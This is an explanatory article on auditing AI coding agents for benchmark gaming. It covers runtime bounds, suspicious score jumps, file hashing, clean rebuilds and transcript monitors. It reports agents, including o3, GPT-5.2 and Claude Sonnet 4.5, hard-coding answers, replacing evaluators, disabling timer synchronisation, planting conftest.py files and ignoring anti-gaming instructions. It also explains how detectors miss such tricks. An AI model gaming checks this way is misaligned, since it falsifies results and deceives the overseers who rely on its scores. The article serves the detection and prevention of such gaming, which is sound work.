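Because a GPU works asynchronously, a badly written harness can produce impossible runtimes by itself. Suppose it starts a timer, launches a kernel that needs 0.2 ms, and stops the timer when the launch command returns 0.01 ms later. The recorded runtime is less than a tenth of the 0.139 ms bound. The kernel may be good, and its author may not know the timing is wrong. The same harness will also make the reference implementation look impossibly fast. If only the submission looks that fast, hidden work is a more likely explanation.

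Ordinary measurement noise can push a runtime slightly below the bound. If a kernel's true runtime is 3% above the bound and individual measurements vary by 5%, some measurements will fall below it. The reported runtime is more likely to be one of these if it is the fastest of many runs rather than the median.

Timing errors can also hide gaming. *TileMaxSim* found that NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, inflated runtimes by a factor of roughly 1.6 because it runs kernels one at a time and replays them. With that much inflation, a kernel that took 70% of the bound would appear to take 112% and pass the check.

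### Choosing where to draw the line

Hari and colleagues flag a runtime only if it is more than 10% below the FP16 bound, which leaves room for measurement noise. For the 4096×4096 multiplication at 1,500 MHz, the threshold is about 0.165 ms. They lock the clock so that the calculated peak matches the chip's behaviour.

The margin also keeps most, but not all, uses of Strassen's method from being flagged. To be 10% below the bound, a kernel must run at 1.11 times the peak for ordinary multiplication. In one analysis, Zhu and colleagues report a gain of about 19.31% over ordinary multiplication. With that gain, a Strassen kernel would trigger the flag only if the ordinary version already reached 93% of the peak.

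A threshold that is too strict wastes the auditor's time on honest work. With the FP32 bound of 2.7 ms, for example, an auditor would flag nearly any competent TF32 or FP16 kernel. Under the FP16 bound these kernels pass, but so do some that skip work. A kernel that uses TF32 and computes only half of each sum would take about 0.23 ms at 80% of the TF32 peak. That is too fast for the full calculation in TF32 but well above the FP16 bound. Separate bounds for each format would catch it, but only if the auditor knew which format the kernel used.

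Results from Hari and colleagues give an idea of how much room a lenient bound leaves for gaming. Across 59 KernelBench problems, the FP16 bound would permit a geometric mean speedup of 7.46× over PyTorch. The fastest kernels that passed the team's checks, chosen from all its experiments, had a geometric mean speedup of 3.91×. A gamed kernel could therefore typically be almost twice as fast as the best accepted one without beating the bound.

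### Gamed results above the bound

Beating the bound doesn't prove gaming. The best evidence on whether a result that stays above it is likely to be free of gaming comes from the same 59 problems, which Hari and colleagues chose for their relevance to language models. They gave three OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) 40 attempts at each problem. Some agents wrote ordinary GPU code, while others used µCUTLASS, a compact language the researchers designed for describing kernels. Some also received guidance based on the hardware bound, such as how far their current kernel was from it.

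After the runs, the researchers applied three detectors:

- **A runtime check** flagged anything more than 10% below the FP16 bound.
- **A language model** read each submission alongside the reference program and a report on the hardware bound. The report lists the operations and data transfers that a legitimate kernel should need, so the model could look for missing work even when the runtime was plausible.
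- **A library check** read the profiler's log of every kernel that ran. If all the names belonged to PyTorch or NVIDIA libraries, the agent had not written a kernel of its own.

The runtime check seldom fired. It was most active for GPT-5-mini with guidance, and even there it caught only a few attempts. Most gamed submissions were simply not fast enough to beat the bound. (The study timed its kernels with Nsight Compute, so if the profiler inflated runtimes as much as it did in *TileMaxSim*, the check may have missed some that were.)

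The kinds of gaming the language model found help explain this. Some submissions left out a small step, such as adding a bias or limiting the range of the output. These steps take almost no time compared with a large matrix multiplication, so leaving them out barely changes the runtime. Others ignored the input and returned a stored or constant answer, which the model flagged between 104 and 139 times in each set of GPT-5.2 runs. Even then, the runtime can stay above the bound if the kernel writes the answer out each time. On a task that reads and writes equal amounts of data, writing alone takes at least half the bound, so a kernel that writes at half the available bandwidth will take exactly as long as the bound. There is no reason to expect submissions that only call a library to beat the bound.

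For GPT-5.2 with µCUTLASS and no guidance, the three detectors together excluded 306 of 2,360 attempts, or about 13%. The exclusions lowered the average speedup from 5.34× to 2.85×, and the difference was mostly due to gaming. Even the unfiltered average is below the 7.46× that the bound permits, so an auditor who compared only the averages would have seen nothing impossible.

The 306 excluded attempts are not 306 separate discoveries, because once an agent had found a shortcut, its later attempts tended to keep it. The total also depends on the language model's judgement and the researchers' rules. The researchers counted a kernel as gaming if it relabelled an array's layout instead of rearranging the data, although they note that some programs could use the result. But they accepted what they called minor issues, such as a kernel that stored a model's weights and would give wrong answers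 if the weights later changed.

Hari and colleagues say that stronger models game more, and contrast GPT-5.2's 306 exclusions with 113 for GPT-5-mini. But in that comparison GPT-5-mini wrote ordinary GPU code, while GPT-5.2 used µCUTLASS. With µCUTLASS, GPT-5-mini had 345 library-only attempts and 50 gamed ones, a higher total than GPT-5.2's. That total also exceeds the maximum of 314 exclusions that the study reports for any set of runs, so its counts don't all seem to follow the same rules. More elaborate gaming does appear to increase with the model's ability, since constant and stored answers were common with GPT-5.2 and rare with the weaker models.

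Selecting the fastest kernels makes the problem worse. For comparison, the researchers used a public archive of kernels from Sakana AI. For each problem, the language model reviewed the fastest correct kernel and, whenever it rejected one for gaming or relying on a library, moved on to the next fastest. It accepted 52 of the 450 kernels it reviewed.

### Telling the agent not to game

An instruction in the prompt would take less work than three detectors. Hari and colleagues tested this approach by repeating the GPT-5-mini runs with explicit instructions not to rely on PyTorch's library or game the benchmark. The table shows how many attempts the detectors flagged with and without these instructions.

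| Agent | Library only, before | Library only, after | Gaming, before | Gaming, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU code | 113 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| µCUTLASS | 345 | 51 | 50 | 95 |
| Ordinary GPU code with guidance | 15 | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| µCUTLASS with guidance | 63 | 26 | 35 | 19 |

The instruction not to use the library mostly worked, reducing the total from 536 to 95. The instruction not to game the benchmark didn't work, and gamed attempts rose from 97 to 126. Each set of runs was done only once with each prompt, so the rise may be chance. Agents that could no longer fall back on the library may also have looked for other shortcuts. The library instruction may have worked better because it describes a specific action, while "don't game the benchmark" leaves the agent to decide what counts as gaming.

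*Agentic Kernel Optimization* added anti-hacking rules to every agent's initial prompt in response to its 1000× speedups. The GPT-5-mini results suggest that such rules can reduce particular behaviours, but that someone still has to check the kernels.

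## Suspicious jumps where no hard limit exists

An auditor can calculate a hardware bound only for a task whose operations and bytes they can count. Nobody can calculate the lowest loss a small language model could reach in ten minutes of training, or the shortest possible runtime of a large Python library. Accuracy has a limit of 100%, but a jump from 60% to 95% doesn't violate it. For results like these, an auditor can only judge whether the number is surprisingly good.

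A jump is suspicious if it is much larger than the auditor would expect from a chosen reference. The usual references are earlier runs by other agents or people, the best human result, the agent's own previous step, and a second measurement of the same submission. The auditor should state which reference they used, because the same score can look ordinary next to one and remarkable next to another.

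### Weighing the honest explanation against gaming

A jump is evidence of gaming only if gamed runs produce such jumps more often than honest runs do. In terms of odds:

odds of gaming after seeing the jump = odds before × (share of gamed runs with such a jump ÷ share of honest runs with such a jump)

Suppose 5% of runs are gamed and a fifth of those show a speedup above 10×. The table shows the chance that a run with such a speedup was gamed, for two kinds of task.

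| Baseline | Gamed runs above 10× | Honest runs above 10× | Chance that a run above 10× was gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 20% | 1% | 51% |
| Slow | 20% | 10% | 10% |

These shares are invented, and a real auditor would have to estimate them from past runs. But they show how much depends on the honest column, which people tend to forget. The absence of a jump also proves little, since with the well-tuned baseline, a run that stays below 10× still has a 4.1% chance of being gamed, barely less than the initial 5%.

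Honest runs can produce very large jumps when the baseline is wasteful. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch code does the full matrix multiplication, including the zeros. The model in *CUDA-L1* wrote a kernel that instead multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by a single number, which made it legitimately 64× as fast. KernelBench's harness flags anything more than 10× as fast as the reference, so it would flag this kernel.

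Sometimes a gamed solution is as fast as an honest one. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) examines GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software libraries. One task concerns a library that selects rows of a dataset by their index. If the indices are consecutive, the library can take all the rows in one slice, which is about 100× faster than gathering them individually. An expert's patch checks every index before taking the slice, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's patch checks only the first, middle and last. Given the indices 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, it takes the slice and returns row 3 instead of row 7. Both patches get their speed from the same slice, so the size of the speedup barely helps distinguish them.

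The correlation of 0.10 that Lin and colleagues found between speedup and distance from the hardware bound has a similar explanation. A kernel's distance from the bound is its baseline's distance divided by the speedup. If all the baselines had been equally far from the bound, a kernel with ten times the speedup would have ended up ten times closer to it. Because the correlation was so weak, the kernels with larger speedups must have started from baselines that were further away, on average in roughly the same proportion. A 10× speedup is therefore unremarkable over a baseline that takes 100 times as long as the bound, but extraordinary over one that takes 12 times as long.

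Lin and colleagues also say that kernels with a 3× speedup closed anywhere from under 20% to over 80% of the gap between PyTorch's runtime and the bound. The lower figure can't be right for a single measurement, because cutting a runtime to a third always closes at least two-thirds of the gap.

### Earlier runs

OpenAI's 2026 contest, Parameter Golf, shows how useful a long record of earlier results can be. Participants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a language model, which had to fit in 16 megabytes along with its code. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* counts more than 2,000 submissions, most of them from people using coding agents. Models were scored in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text the model had not trained on, so lower was better.

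*Parameter Golf*, a history of the contest, reports that six weeks of work by all the entrants lowered the record from 1.2244 to 1.0565, an improvement of 0.17. During that time, some submissions claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0. A score of 0.8 would have beaten even the final record by 0.26.

These scores came from an arithmetic error. The models predicted tokens, which are pieces of text often several bytes long, and the submissions converted each token's probability into probabilities for its bytes. Suppose there are four equally likely two-byte tokens, each beginning with a different byte. Each first byte should have a probability of 0.25, but the submissions' formula took the square root and gave each one 0.5, for a total of 2. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the formula was wrong, and with the correct one the method gained nothing. The score itself had no limit, but reviewers could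 check this requirement in its definition.

Much smaller jumps revealed another problem. On the day before the contest closed, a submission set a record of 1.0576. Others soon claimed 1.047 and 1.043. These were improvements of only about 1%, but they looked implausible because progress had become so slow that the eventual winner beat 1.0576 by just 0.001. The cause was a default setting in a data preparation script, which had put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training data. Most of the affected participants had copied the script unaware of the fault. The scores were invalid, but the jump would have been poor evidence of cheating.

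Earlier runs become a poor reference once they include invalid results. OpenAI noticed that when a submission broke the rules and scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied its method and built on it. If a leaky submission scoring 1.043 stays on the leaderboard, the next leaky submission, at 1.042, looks like a normal small improvement. An auditor should therefore compare new results with ones that have passed review.

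A statistical threshold has the same weakness. *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a training run that kept the last 100 rewards and clipped any that were more than 1.5 standard deviations from their mean, to stop abnormal timings from distorting the training. The rule would be too sensitive as a flag for human review, because about 7% of honest results would be above the upper limit if they followed a bell curve.

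One extreme value has the opposite effect. If 99 speedups are 1× and one is a false 101×, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the next speedup has to exceed 17× to stand out. The lab reduces this problem by capping the speedup it rewards at 3×. An auditor could instead use the logarithms of the speedups, which would lower the threshold in this example to about 2.1×.

### The best human result

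A human result proves that honest work can reach that level, but honest work might go further, since the human may have missed something or stopped when the code was good enough. A result above the human one may deserve a look, but a result at or below it could still be gamed.

GSO counts a task as solved if the patch passes the tests and achieves at least 95% of an expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain used GPT-5 to judge the patches, and it classified an average of 30% of attempts as gaming, including 18% that passed the correctness tests. The share of gamed patches fell as they raised the required speedup. Most of the gaming evidently produced smaller speedups than the expert's patch, so a search for superhuman speedups would have missed it.

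At the 95% threshold, 1–5% of all attempts were still gamed. The gamed share of successes is higher. If a model is credited with solving 20% of the tasks but gamed 4% of all tasks, a fifth of its successes came from gaming. When Shetty and Jain penalized gamed patches, OpenAI's o3 fell from second place on the leaderboard to sixth.

### METR's search for high scores

METR staff looked for gaming on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks with open-ended scores, by inspecting o3's unusually high-scoring runs by hand. They found gaming in three families of tasks, then read every o3 run in those families. They found far more cases this way, because many attempts at gaming had failed and left the score no higher than usual.

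An auditor checking a leaderboard could reasonably ignore failed attempts to cheat, since they don't make a reported score false, but an auditor measuring how often a model tries to cheat has to count them. METR's second pass didn't fully solve the problem of missed attempts, because it covered only families in which a high score had already exposed gaming. It would have missed any other family in which every attempt failed, or succeeded but earned only a middling score.

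The search also produced cases that were hard to classify. The instructions for one task, Restricted MLM, limit the agent to a small set of PyTorch operations. Models often used forbidden operations, which the scoring code didn't always catch, and got very high scores. METR left this task out of its findings because it couldn't tell whether the models were exploiting the scorer or had forgotten the instructions.

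People have also attempted METR's tasks, with money on offer for better scores. METR knows of only one case in which a person gamed a task the way the models did. The human scores are therefore a fairly clean reference, although in rare cases people cheated in other ways, such as starting their clock late.

The method could not work on HCAST, another set of METR's tasks. Many HCAST tasks are scored pass or fail, and no score can exceed 1. An agent that successfully games a task gets the same score as one that solves it, so gaming produces no anomalously high scores. METR had a language model read the runs instead.

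METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and reports that it was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench. METR suggests this may be because agents could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Different search methods could also explain some of the gap, since people read every run in three RE-Bench families, while the HCAST search relied on a monitor that METR calls crude.

### The agent's previous step and repeated measurements

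Comparing each version of an agent's code with the previous one removes some of the uncertainty about the baseline. Both versions are measured on the same task and against the same reference code, so a slow baseline alone can't explain why, for example, the twelfth version is eight times as fast as the eleventh.

However, it can miss shortcuts and flag honest progress. The first version has no earlier version to compare with, and an agent that finds a shortcut early and keeps it, as the agents in Hari and colleagues' study tended to, shows no further jump. Honest progress can also be abrupt. *CUDA-L1* describes "gatekeeper" techniques that a kernel needs before other optimizations have much effect, so the runtime might hardly change for several steps and then drop sharply.

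*CUDA-L1* timed a kernel again, on another GPU of the same model, if its speedup was above 3× or more than twice the previous best. It accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. In the current version of the paper, a language model also examines the code after a "significant leap".

A second measurement is good for catching random errors, but it is much less useful when both measurements are wrong for the same reason, as they were here.

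### How a third of the kernels distorted CUDA-L1's average

The first version of *CUDA-L1* reported a mean speedup of 17.7× over KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a maximum of 449×. To limit random variation during training, the team measured each kernel for 30 minutes, ran the kernel and the reference in random order, and discarded results that varied too much. It also tested the finished kernels on five other GPU models, where the mean speedups ranged from 13.9× to 19.0×.

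The speedups were repeatable, but many were false. The current version reports that 82 of the 250 kernels exploited untimed streams, which produced an overall speedup of 18×. The timer missed the same work on every run and every GPU, so the long measurements and extra hardware could not reveal the problem. A second measurement has to differ from the first in the part that might be wrong, and here that meant waiting for all the streams before stopping the clock.

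The correction reduced the mean by 82%, to 3.12×, but the median by only 22%, from 1.81× to 1.42×. If the 168 kernels that did not use the loophole averaged 3.12×, the other 82 must have averaged about 48× to bring the overall mean to 18×.

Gaming can distort the median too. If the 82 gamed kernels had the highest speedups, the median of all 250 was about the 75th percentile of the other 168. If more than half the kernels had been gamed, the median itself could have been a gamed result. A median close to 1 with a mean of 18 is a reason to look at individual tasks.

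The first version also broke its results down by type of task:

| Type of task | Tasks | Mean | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 100 | 12.3× | 1.65× | 9.28× |
| Short sequences of operations | 100 | 6.39× | 1.61× | 4.42× |
| Whole neural networks | 50 | 50.8× | 2.66× | 22.9× |

The 50 whole networks contributed 58% of the sum used to calculate the overall mean speedup. Half of them had speedups of at most 2.66×, and a quarter had speedups of at least 22.9×. The paper took the high average as a sign that its method was especially good at complex computations.

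Whole networks usually spend much of their time on matrix multiplications and similar operations, for which PyTorch already calls well-tuned libraries. A 20× gain is therefore harder to explain on a whole network than on a single operation with wasteful reference code. The fastest dozen networks would have been a good place for an auditor to start reading.

### Finding the step where the gain appeared

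If the agent saved its intermediate versions, the auditor can find the change that produced the jump. Suppose successive versions of a program took 12.0, 11.1, 9.8, 9.7 and 0.6 seconds. The auditor would examine the code that changed between the last two versions, which may be only a few lines.

A profiler, which records how much time each part of a program takes, can then provide a rough limit. If the changed function accounted for a fraction f of the runtime, making it instantaneous would give

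largest speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

If the function took 60% of the program's 9.7-second runtime, Amdahl's law says that speeding up that function alone could make the program at most 1/0.4 = 2.5× as fast. The program became about 16× as fast, so either the change also reduced work elsewhere, which does happen, or the measurement is wrong.

One of o3's patches for GSO would stand out in such a comparison. o3's task was to speed up part of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Its patch added a file that Python runs automatically at start-up. This file made the benchmark load another copy of NumPy and inserted o3's own functions into it, so the benchmark never ran the code that o3 was supposed to optimize.

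The profile is less helpful when the agent has deleted something slow. On another GSO task, a Gemini model removed the code that Pydantic, a data-checking library, uses to register new classes. That code was the bottleneck, so the gain was about as large as one would expect from a profile. But programs could no longer save objects of those classes to disk, a feature that the tests didn't cover. The auditor has to read what the agent removed and consider whether anyone needed it.

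### When the jump is real

People can object that these flags penalize the results researchers most want. A true breakthrough is a large jump from earlier work, often achieved by a method that looks odd. In Parameter Golf, one submission looked like cheating because it kept training its model on the test documents during the evaluation. However, it scored each chunk of text before training on it and started afresh with each document, and OpenAI accepted the method after reviewing it.

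The usual reply is that a flag only determines what people review first. When OpenAI received hundreds of submissions in a day, for example, it used a bot to monitor them and flag some for human review. An honest participant who was flagged might lose some time but would keep the result.

This reply fails if the flag has automatic consequences. With the 3× cap in the AMD project, for example, the legitimate 64× kernel for diagonal matrices would get no more reward than a kernel that was 3× as fast. That may be acceptable during training, where a model that gets a large reward for a false result will learn to repeat it. On a leaderboard or in a research project, it would mean discarding the best result.

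Reviewers with limited time should also avoid ranking results by size alone. The 64× speedup is easy to explain to anyone who knows what a diagonal matrix is, but the improvement of 0.015 bits per byte had no obvious explanation until someone traced it to a default setting in a data script.

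## Comparing the evaluation files before and after a run

An agent that can write to the directory containing the tests or the timing script can change its own score. The auditor can check for this directly, without judging whether the score is believable, so the check works as well for a 5% gain as for a 500% one. It has five steps:

1. List the files that determine the score: tests, scorer, timer, reference answers, baseline and configuration.
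2. Before the run, save a copy of each file and record its cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents.
3. After the run, calculate the hashes again and compare them.
4. Read any difference.
5. Restore the originals and score the submission again.

Changing a single character in a file gives it a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under a modern hash function such as SHA-256, so matching hashes mean the contents are the same. A mismatch shows only that something changed, and the auditor needs the saved copy to find out what. The copies and hashes must be stored where the agent can't write, or it could replace them too.

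### One changed line

Suppose an agent has to speed up a program that processes records, and reports a speedup of 6×. The auditor compares the hashes, shortened here to four characters:

| File | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|
| Output checker | 4e1c | 4e1c |
| Timing script | 9b07 | c52f |
| Baseline | 71ad | 71ad |
| Configuration | e830 | e830 |

The only difference is one line in the timing script, which now has the submission process 110 records instead of 600. The submission takes 0.1 ms per record, so its runtime drops from 60 ms to 11 ms. The baseline still processes 600 records in 66 ms, so the script computes a speedup of 66/11 = 6×. With the original script restored, the speedup is 66/60 = 1.1×.

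Scoring again with the restored script shows how much of the result came from the edit, which in this case was almost all of it. If the restored script had also given 6×, the edit would not have affected the result, though the auditor might still want to know why the agent made it.

### What the list of files can miss

An agent can affect the score by adding a file instead of changing one. pytest, a common testing tool for Python, automatically loads any file called conftest.py that it finds. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system for running coding agents, where an agent once used such a file to bypass the tests. Every original file could have kept its hash, so the auditor has to compare the list of files as well as their contents.

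Programmers usually track changes to a project's files with git, but git's settings are often in the same directory as the project, and an agent can tell git to ignore a file. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, captures changes without relying on those settings. It also compares the grading program's hash with that of the published release, and flags oddities such as a reward file that exists before grading begins.

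Restoring the project's files may not restore everything that affects the score. Yan and colleagues point out that git's reset and clean commands leave other parts of the environment unchanged, which can include installed packages, the time zone and running processes. By default, their system starts a new sandbox, applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project and restores the official tests.

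A comparison at the start and end of a run also misses a file that the agent changed and then changed back. A process that the agent leaves running could also alter files after the comparison. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which asks agents to build AI tools for biology, stops all the agent's processes before evaluation so that none can modify the submitted model after time runs out. It also hashes the submitted files before and after scoring and rejects any that changed. *Relic* (2026) does much the same with the whole directory it scores, which ensures that the code an auditor later reads is the code that was scored.

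### Files that the agent only read

Reading a file doesn't change its hash, so the comparison won't detect an agent that copies the expected answers from a test file into its program. An access log, which records every file that a program opens, can show that the test file was opened.

A log entry showing that an agent read a file is most informative when honest work would never need that file. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hides a file containing the correct answer and flags any attempt to read it. Reads of ordinary test files are harder to judge, because an agent with permission to run the tests has good reason to read them. The auditor then has to check the submitted code for signs that the agent misused what it read. The review guide in *TestJack* (2026) suggests looking for constants that match expected outputs and code that checks whether a test is running.

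Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, used a scripted attacker that edited the evaluation code and read the held-out test data in three machine-learning tasks. When the harness recorded hash changes and scored with a clean copy of the evaluation code, the edits stopped working, but the attacker still read the test data in every run. When the harness only blocked access to the test data, the edits worked in every run. Using the two defences together stopped both attacks.

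They also ran agents without an attack script. These agents tried to tamper with the evaluation in half the runs and never tried to read the test data. The rate was exactly half with each language model, and each model ran equally often in two agent designs, so one design may have tried to tamper in every run and the other in none. Both models were also small and old, so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents do.

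Atinafu and Cohen report no false positives, but their honest control made no edits at all, so its hashes could not have changed. The result therefore doesn't show how often the check would flag an honest agent that does edit files. In 11 of 240 control runs with no protections, the reported score differed from the trusted one without any tampering. Atinafu and Cohen label such runs inconclusive, because a mismatch between scores isn't enough to show tampering.

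The access log can also miss files that the agent reads through a separate process. Protecting the evaluation code made the unscripted agents' runs roughly 25–31% longer.

### Changes made in memory

A submission that runs in the same process as the harness can replace one of the harness's functions in memory, and the hashes of the files on disk will still match. In the published examples of OpenAI's o3 gaming METR's tasks, the model either did this or found an answer already in memory.

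| What o3 altered or used | How it worked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equality test | The submission returned a special object that counted as equal to anything | The object's type; a mismatch when the harness compares plain numbers |
| Evaluator function | The submission replaced it with a function that always reported success | The replacement in the submitted code; a perfect score for a trivial program |
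| Timer | The submission disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU | A changed function in memory; a runtime near zero |
| Precomputed answer | The kernel searched through the functions that had called it, found the grader's answer and returned it | Code that inspects the calling functions; a longer runtime when no answer is available |

The timer and the precomputed answer come from the same submission. The submission also contained a real kernel, which ran whenever the code could not find the grader's answer. Anyone who tried the submission outside the grader could have got a correct result and seen nothing wrong except the slower runtime. In all these cases the evidence was in o3's submitted code, which an auditor would expect to change because the agent was supposed to write it.

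Some harnesses check their own functions during a run. Lin and colleagues record the memory addresses of critical timing functions before running the submission and check the addresses again afterward. If the submission has replaced a function, the address will be different. They also accept only ordinary PyTorch arrays as output, which would have excluded o3's special object. The address check has to cover everything the timer depends on, since o3 disabled the wait command rather than the clock. It could also miss a change inside a function whose address stays the same.

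A harness can also inspect a submission's code before running it. The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* rejects any submission that it finds patching the timing functions, the reference code or the evaluation code. Inspection works only if the code is readable, and Lin and colleagues have seen submissions that hid compiled machine code inside a text string and loaded it at run time.

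Keeping the submission away from the code that judges it is safer. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) rescores solutions with a strict evaluator that doesn't use pytest. The evaluator loads the solution in a separate process, calls the required function and compares the answers as text. A submission that quits early to fake a pass fails because it returns no answer. An object that compares equal to everything fails because its text differs from the expected answer, and a planted conftest.py has no effect because the evaluator never loads it.

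### Rebuilding the submission in a clean directory

Most changes to the evaluation files can't affect the score if the harness inserts only the agent's own code into a fresh copy of everything else. *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for 50 tasks in which agents write GPU code for physics simulations. Each task's starter code has locked sections, including the timer, and sections for the agent to fill in.

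Before compiling a submission, the harness compares the locked sections with the starter code. It ignores differences in comments and spacing, which would change a hash but not the program. It then copies the submission into a clean directory, restores the locked sections and rebuilds the program with its own protected driver and evaluator. The harness ignores any compiled program the agent left behind. Each timed run starts in a new process so it can't reuse results held in memory from an earlier run.

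Sun and colleagues tested six agents once on each task, for a total of 300 submissions. Only one submission that passed the numerical checks failed the audit. All the audit failures came from the fixed comparisons, which found changed or missing locked code or forbidden changes to the build settings. The researchers also used a language model to check for untimed work, network access and parallel agents, and it flagged no violations. There may have been none, but the study did not measure how many the model would have missed.

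A clean rebuild does not remove an exploit from the submission itself. For example, o3's replacement evaluator would still be there after the rebuild and would work again if the harness ran it in the same process as the real evaluator.

Rebuilding can also change an honest result. Yan and colleagues ran 500 known-good fixes for software bugs under different conditions, and 15 of them passed in some and failed in others. Blocking outgoing network traffic from the sandbox affected 11 of these. A lower score after restoration therefore doesn't prove that the agent's edits had inflated the original score. To check that the rebuilt harness works, Yan and colleagues confirm before training that the known-good fix passes and that an empty fix fails. They rejected two tasks because the empty fix passed.

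### Innocent edits and written rules

An agent may have a good reason to edit an evaluation file, such as a mistake in the test or a program that needs a newer version of a library. To judge an edit, the auditor has to check how it affected the comparison with the baseline. Suppose a baseline takes 12 ms, and an agent updates a library and submits a version that takes 6 ms. If the baseline takes only 8 ms with the new library, the agent's own code accounts for a speedup of 1.33×, not 2×. The update may still be useful, but the auditor should time both programs with the same library.

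Ordinary software work often requires changing the tests. An agent that fixes a bug would normally add a test for it, and one that changes a feature may need to rewrite the old tests. A hash comparison would flag every such run. To avoid this, the harness can let the agent edit the project's tests but use its own copies for scoring, and a reviewer can assess the agent's tests separately.

A written rule on permitted edits makes many cases easier to decide. Sun and colleagues allow agents to change compilation flags but not the list of source files, the build scripts or the locked code. A program can enforce most of this without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions. An honest agent can also learn from the rule in advance what will disqualify it.

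One of their early trials shows why the wording matters. A GPT model prepared part of a calculation in an untimed function, then reused the result in the timed part. This can be reasonable in practice, since a program that solves many similar problems may need to do the preparation only once. The current task locks that function and explicitly requires all such preparation to happen in the timed part, so the same choice would now clearly break the rules.

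Vague rules still leave room for disagreement about whether an agent broke them. In a case from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests, then added a new test file to the project's test directory and ran it. It had not changed any existing test, and it might have added the file only to check its own work. A rule that the test directory must be unchanged at the end of the run would remove the ambiguity, and a hash comparison could enforce it.

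The GPT-5-mini runs with anti-gaming instructions showed that written rules may not prevent violations. METR got a similar result on one task when it told o3 either to solve the problem as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. With each instruction, o3 still planned to game the task in most of its 20 attempts.

### Three methods on the same tasks

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared edit detection with two other methods. They gave 154 difficult programming-contest problems to three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent had ten minutes in a directory where it could edit the problem, a solution template, the test cases and the script that ran them. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, such as ones that accepted only one of several correct answers.

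The researchers withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. They flagged a run if the agent had edited or deleted a test file, or if its solution passed the visible tests but failed a withheld one. Language models also judged each solution from the problem statement and the final code. People then reviewed the flagged runs.

The published percentages correspond to 14 gamed runs out of 462. In 13, the agent hard-coded answers or read them from the test file, and in the other it edited the test script. The table shows how many each method flagged. The figures for GPT-5 cover only Codex and Claude Code, where the paper reports 12 gamed runs, although its percentages correspond to 11.

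| Method | Gamed runs flagged | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Edit detection | 1 of 14 | 5 |
| Held-out tests | 7 of 14 | 7 |
| GPT-5 reading the final code | 10 of 12 | 3 |

Edit detection flagged six runs, all of them Gemini's. In five, Gemini deleted the test script after its solution had passed, probably because it learned in training to clean up after itself. (The paper puts the number of deletions at six in one passage, which may include the edited script.) In the remaining run, Gemini treated the script's handling of input and output as wrong, so it changed the script and also removed the time limit. Gabor and colleagues class this as gaming, but the solution was also correct under the original script. So none of the six flags exposed a false score, and the method missed every hard-coded answer.

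The method detected the changes it was designed to detect, but these agents tended to put the answers in their own solution file rather than change the tests. Gabor and colleagues note that agents edited tests much more often in *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task, even though its instructions forbade editing them. The number of edits this method finds therefore depends on how much incentive agents have to change the tests.

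Held-out tests missed three gamed runs because the solutions failed even the visible tests. Claude Code had hard-coded only some of the answers. Four other gamed runs passed every test, including Gemini's run with the edited script. Of the seven other flagged runs, three were too slow, one missed an unusual case and three used shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. Claude Code wrote three more shortcut solutions that passed all the tests.

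GPT-5 missed two gamed solutions to a problem with an incorrect test case. It could not see the tests, so a deliberate attempt to match the wrong answer may have looked like an ordinary mistake. Two of its three false alarms were programs that calculated the right answer and then hard-coded the arbitrary number of decimal places the tests required. GPT-5 also saw only the final solution file, so it could not have detected an edited test script.

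These figures probably overstate the methods' recall, because the researchers only spot-checked the runs that no method had flagged. Contest solutions are also short and self-contained, which makes them easier to judge than changes spread across a large project.

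## Monitors that read the agent's transcript

Unlike a judge that sees only the final code, a monitor that reads the transcript can detect an agent editing the test script, because the edit appears among the agent's commands. It can also detect an agent that reads an answer file without changing it, or one that tries a trick that fails without changing the score. But a monitor relies on judgment, and it can flag legitimate work or miss cheating.

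### What a monitor reads and returns

The monitor's input normally starts with the task's instructions, because identifying a forbidden shortcut depends on what the task allows. The agent's messages, commands and tool outputs follow in order, usually with numbered steps. Some auditors add the agent's written reasoning, the scoring code or measurements they made after the run.

The monitor also gets its own instructions, which define gaming and may list things that don't count, such as honest mistakes. It typically returns a score for how suspicious the run looks, a list of the suspicious step numbers and a short explanation. The auditor chooses the threshold score at which a run gets flagged. A lower threshold catches more gamed runs but also flags more honest ones.

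In METR's 2025 search of o3's HCAST runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each transcript and looked for cheating or "hacky" ways of getting a high score. METR prompted it to give the numbers of the steps involved, "weigh up the evidence for and against intentional cheating", and estimate the probability that the agent had cheated intentionally rather than by accident. METR staff then reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

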